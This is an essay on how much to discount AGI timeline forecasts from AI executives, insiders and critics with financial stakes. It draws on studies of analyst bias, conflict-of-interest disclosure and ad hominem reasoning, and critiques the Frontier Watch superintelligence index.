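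Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, looked at how people traded on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts gave their recommendations. An earlier version of the study, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), covers more than 120,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002, of which fewer than 5% were to sell. The researchers treated trades below $20,000 as the work of individuals and trades above $50,000 as the work of institutions such as pension funds. After recommendations from unaffiliated analysts, the two groups behaved like this:

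| Analyst's advice | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No unusual trading | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders read each positive or neutral recommendation as one step worse than it sounded, and they discounted praise from affiliated analysts even further. Small traders took the words literally and were just as keen on a share when the analyst praising it was affiliated. Over a year, someone who followed affiliated analysts literally would have done 17.8% worse than the market, compared with 4.5% worse for someone who followed unaffiliated analysts.

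Small traders may not have known which analysts had ties to which companies, because finding out took some work. But anyone following recommendations could have noticed that analysts hardly ever said "sell". Small traders also responded less to praise from brokers that never underwrote anything, although those brokers' advice was the least biased. They became warier only after the scandals of 2001 and 2002, when the public learned that an analyst at Merrill Lynch had privately called shares "crap" while recommending them.

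The blog Overcoming Bias turned the result into a rule, which is to lower ordinary analysts' recommendations by one step and affiliated analysts' by two. The same rule works for AGI. If nearly every AI company leader says "within three years", that is equivalent to "buy". A leader who says "perhaps ten years" is then saying "hold", which is bad news for anyone hoping for AGI soon. Readers who take either forecast literally make the same mistake as small traders who take analysts' recommendations literally.

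### Discounting, but by too little

In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), the researchers paid students to guess accurately how much money was in six jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value. The researchers paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was too high. For half of the advisers paid for high guesses, a line in large bold type told the guesser about this conflict of interest.

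Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error per jar | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. The gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, so guessers didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to mark their advice down, or because they felt that people who had been warned could look after themselves.

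The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only by luck. People tend to underestimate jars of coins, and the inflated advice offset that on average while making the guesses for individual jars worse. The increase in discounting was also too small to rule out chance. A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided the problem with the jars by using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they shared the guesser's interest, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict of interest and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that guessers again earned less after disclosure.

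The effect on advisers seems better supported than the effect on listeners. A later replication of the house experiment again found that advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their conflict of interest, but found little or no sign that listeners discounted more or became less accurate. Experiments by other researchers have even found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

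Cain writes that most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, whereas the bias is more often unintentional. This misunderstanding is a common reason for discounting too little, because a listener who decides that an AI executive is sincere may stop discounting altogether. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) separated deliberate from sincere bias by comparing stock analysts' recommendations with the same analysts' earnings forecasts. A sincere optimist should be too positive in both, while an analyst trying to influence small investors has reason to inflate mainly the recommendations. Either kind of bias would have cost money to an investor who took the recommendations literally.

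Even people warned about deliberate manipulation may fail to allow for it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

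A reader who hears "2028" from a chief executive is therefore likely to end up too close to 2028, even if suspicious. Writing down a range of dates before listening helps, and so does reading the executive's forecast alongside one from someone without the same stake. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had unconflicted advice, but only if they knew which was which, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both arrived at the same time, so looking up an expert panel's date a week after the interview may be too late.

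### Treating a motive as a refutation

Other people discount too much. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments, with 1,766 participants, on advisers who had a conflict of interest but gave good advice. Learning about the conflict made people trust the adviser less and want to switch to someone else, even when they had all the information they needed to see that the advice was good. The effect shrank when the researchers explained that the adviser couldn't control the circumstances that caused the conflict. Almost everyone who works at a leading AI company has a financial stake in it, so a researcher's shares give her a reason to be biased but are little evidence about her character.

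Accusations about motive can also be as persuasive as evidence. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues showed 439 students and 199 other adults scientific claims along with an attack on the evidence, the scientist, or both. Attacking the scientist may have damaged the claim as much as attacking the evidence did. An accusation of a conflict of interest may have been as damaging as one of fraud.

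An ad hominem argument is aimed at the speaker instead of the claim. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote several books on such arguments, thought pointing out a bias was often reasonable, because it gives the listener grounds to trust the speaker's word less and to ask harder questions. It becomes a fallacy when someone treats the bias as proof that the claim is false, or as an excuse for not listening at all. In 1864 the novelist Charles Kingsley accused John Henry Newman, a Catholic priest, of condoning dishonesty, and then asked how he could know that Newman's replies weren't more of it. Newman called this "poisoning the wells", because once readers shared Kingsley's doubt, nothing Newman wrote could count in his favour.

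Most claims about AGI mix argument with testimony, so it makes sense to judge the two separately. Suppose an executive says that AI will automate his company's research by 2029. He cites published tests in which AI completes longer and longer tasks, says that an unreleased model continues the trend, and concludes that a few more years of this will be enough. Anyone can look up the tests to see whether he has reported them correctly, so his motive doesn't matter there. Readers have only his word for the unreleased model, so they should discount that claim. His conclusion is an argument, which readers can assess directly by asking whether research consists of tasks like those in the tests.

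A speaker's motive is still a good reason to look for what he left out. The tests he cites might be real but also be the two, out of ten, on which AI improved fastest. The reader should check the other eight and, if they show the same trend, drop the suspicion.

### Ignoring people who know more because they gain more

In a study of how laypeople can choose between experts, Goldman says that if one expert has a clear bias and the other doesn't, a layperson may trust the second one more, provided there is no other reason to prefer either. With AI there often is another reason, because the people with the most to gain from a new model usually work for the company building it, and they see it months before anyone else.

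Discarding testimony because the speaker is biased can mean discarding the better evidence. In an invented example, a reader at first thinks a company's new model is equally likely to be a big advance or a small one. An employee who has tested the model would call it a big advance 95% of the time if it were one and 50% of the time if it weren't, which is a serious bias. The likelihood ratio is still 1.9, so the employee's praise should raise the reader's estimate that the model is a big advance from 50% to 66%. An honest outsider who hasn't seen the model guesses correctly 55% of the time, so the outsider's praise should raise the estimate only to 55%.

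Insiders' knowledge doesn't always outweigh their bias. A bank that has just sold a company's shares ought to know the company well, yet its analysts' advice on the company did worse than other analysts' advice. AI insiders have a better record, at least over short periods. Demis Hassabis said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, announced a solution 20 months later, but forecasters who had dismissed his statement would still have predicted AI's progress better by taking it seriously.

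The discount should depend on the question as well as the speaker. An employee who has used the model due out next year has an advantage over outsiders in predicting next year but hardly any in predicting 2040. Her shares give her the same reason to be optimistic about both. A reader can ask what she has seen that others haven't, and whether the forecast depends on it. Former employees and outside testers may have some of the same knowledge and a smaller stake, although what a former employee knows goes out of date quickly.

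### Suspecting only one side

It is easy to see what an AI company gains from claiming that AGI is near and to forget that a critic of the claim may also gain, for example by selling a book. People seem to make a similar mistake about psychology. Psychologists widely accept that researchers have a career incentive to find striking results, but Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, point out that people seem to assume that those who repeat the experiments have no such incentive. Top journals publish failures to replicate important findings, while successful replications get much less attention, so someone who repeats a famous experiment also has something to gain from a failure to replicate it.

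Our own interests affect whom we suspect. In an experiment by Bruton and Sacco, people reviewed other researchers' financial conflicts, and the reviewers' judgements tended to follow their own interests or their institution's. A reader who owns Nvidia shares or fears losing a job to AI isn't a neutral judge of other people's motives either.

A simple test is to ask whether the same motive would count against a speaker you agree with. The test works best if you describe the motive without mentioning what the speaker concludes about AGI. For example, Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun each run a company that has raised at least a billion dollars for one approach to AI, and each would lose a lot if investors stopped believing in that approach. Anyone who dismisses one of them for that reason and quotes the other as an independent expert should be able to explain why the motive matters in only one case.

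Sometimes there is a good reason not to discount a claim for motive, but it should apply equally to both sides. LeCun's defenders can say that he held his view of language models years before he had a company to finance. If that excuses LeCun, it should also excuse Shane Legg, who wrote in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, that he had for a decade expected roughly human-level AI in about 2025.

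Passing the test doesn't require giving everyone the same discount, because a founder with billions of dollars in shares has more at stake than a professor with a reputation to protect. Finding a motive on one side also doesn't support the other side, as Scott Alexander said about reversing a biased view.

### Trusting a forecaster for having no stake

Readers who think interested speakers are biased may look for someone with no interest at all. Frontier Watch, a project that tracks AI companies, offers what it calls an "incentive-isolated" estimate of how close the world is to superintelligence. Its publisher, Q16 PBC, is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Q16 has no AI model of its own and isn't using a predicted date to raise money.

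Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, explains that the estimate comes from experts who separately score AI in five areas, such as reasoning and the ability to improve itself. *Frontier Watch* publishes the median and the spread on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is superintelligence. It releases nothing until at least ten qualified people have answered. Scoring separately is a good idea because it stops panellists from copying one another.

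Caruso acknowledges that independence "removes one bias, not all of them" and doesn't make the panel right, and he names the choice of experts as the biggest problem. Q16 PBC asks in its call for volunteers that panellists not work for any of the companies they assess. That rule removes a source of bias, but it also excludes the people who have seen the newest models. It doesn't mention shares, so an investor in those companies could apparently still take part. People who volunteer to measure how far away superintelligence is probably think about it more than most experts do, and may expect it sooner.

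He also discloses that Frontier Watch sells a paid tier called "Pro", but argues that this gives it an incentive to be accurate and not to favour any particular date. That argument would be more convincing if anyone could measure the index's accuracy. Caruso says that a real forecast needs a date and a definition people can check, and he acknowledges that the index has no date and no crisp definition of superintelligence, so a score of 0.4 could never turn out to be wrong. Subscriptions might also be hard to sell if the score stayed at 0.1 for five years, because subscribers have more reason to keep paying when it moves.

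Even the direction of a bias can be hard to guess. In 2024 Masayoshi Son said superintelligence was about ten years away, and by mid-2026 he was saying about two. According to Caruso, Son explained that he had deliberately made the first estimate long. If that is true, anyone who had lengthened the ten-year estimate to allow for an investor's optimism would have corrected in the wrong direction.

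Dismissing the index because its publisher sells subscriptions would be a mistake, since a lack of financial interest is not evidence of skill. Superforecasters with no stake in the answer still underestimated recent progress. If Frontier Watch asked its panel for a few dated predictions along with each score, readers could start judging the panel by its results within a year.
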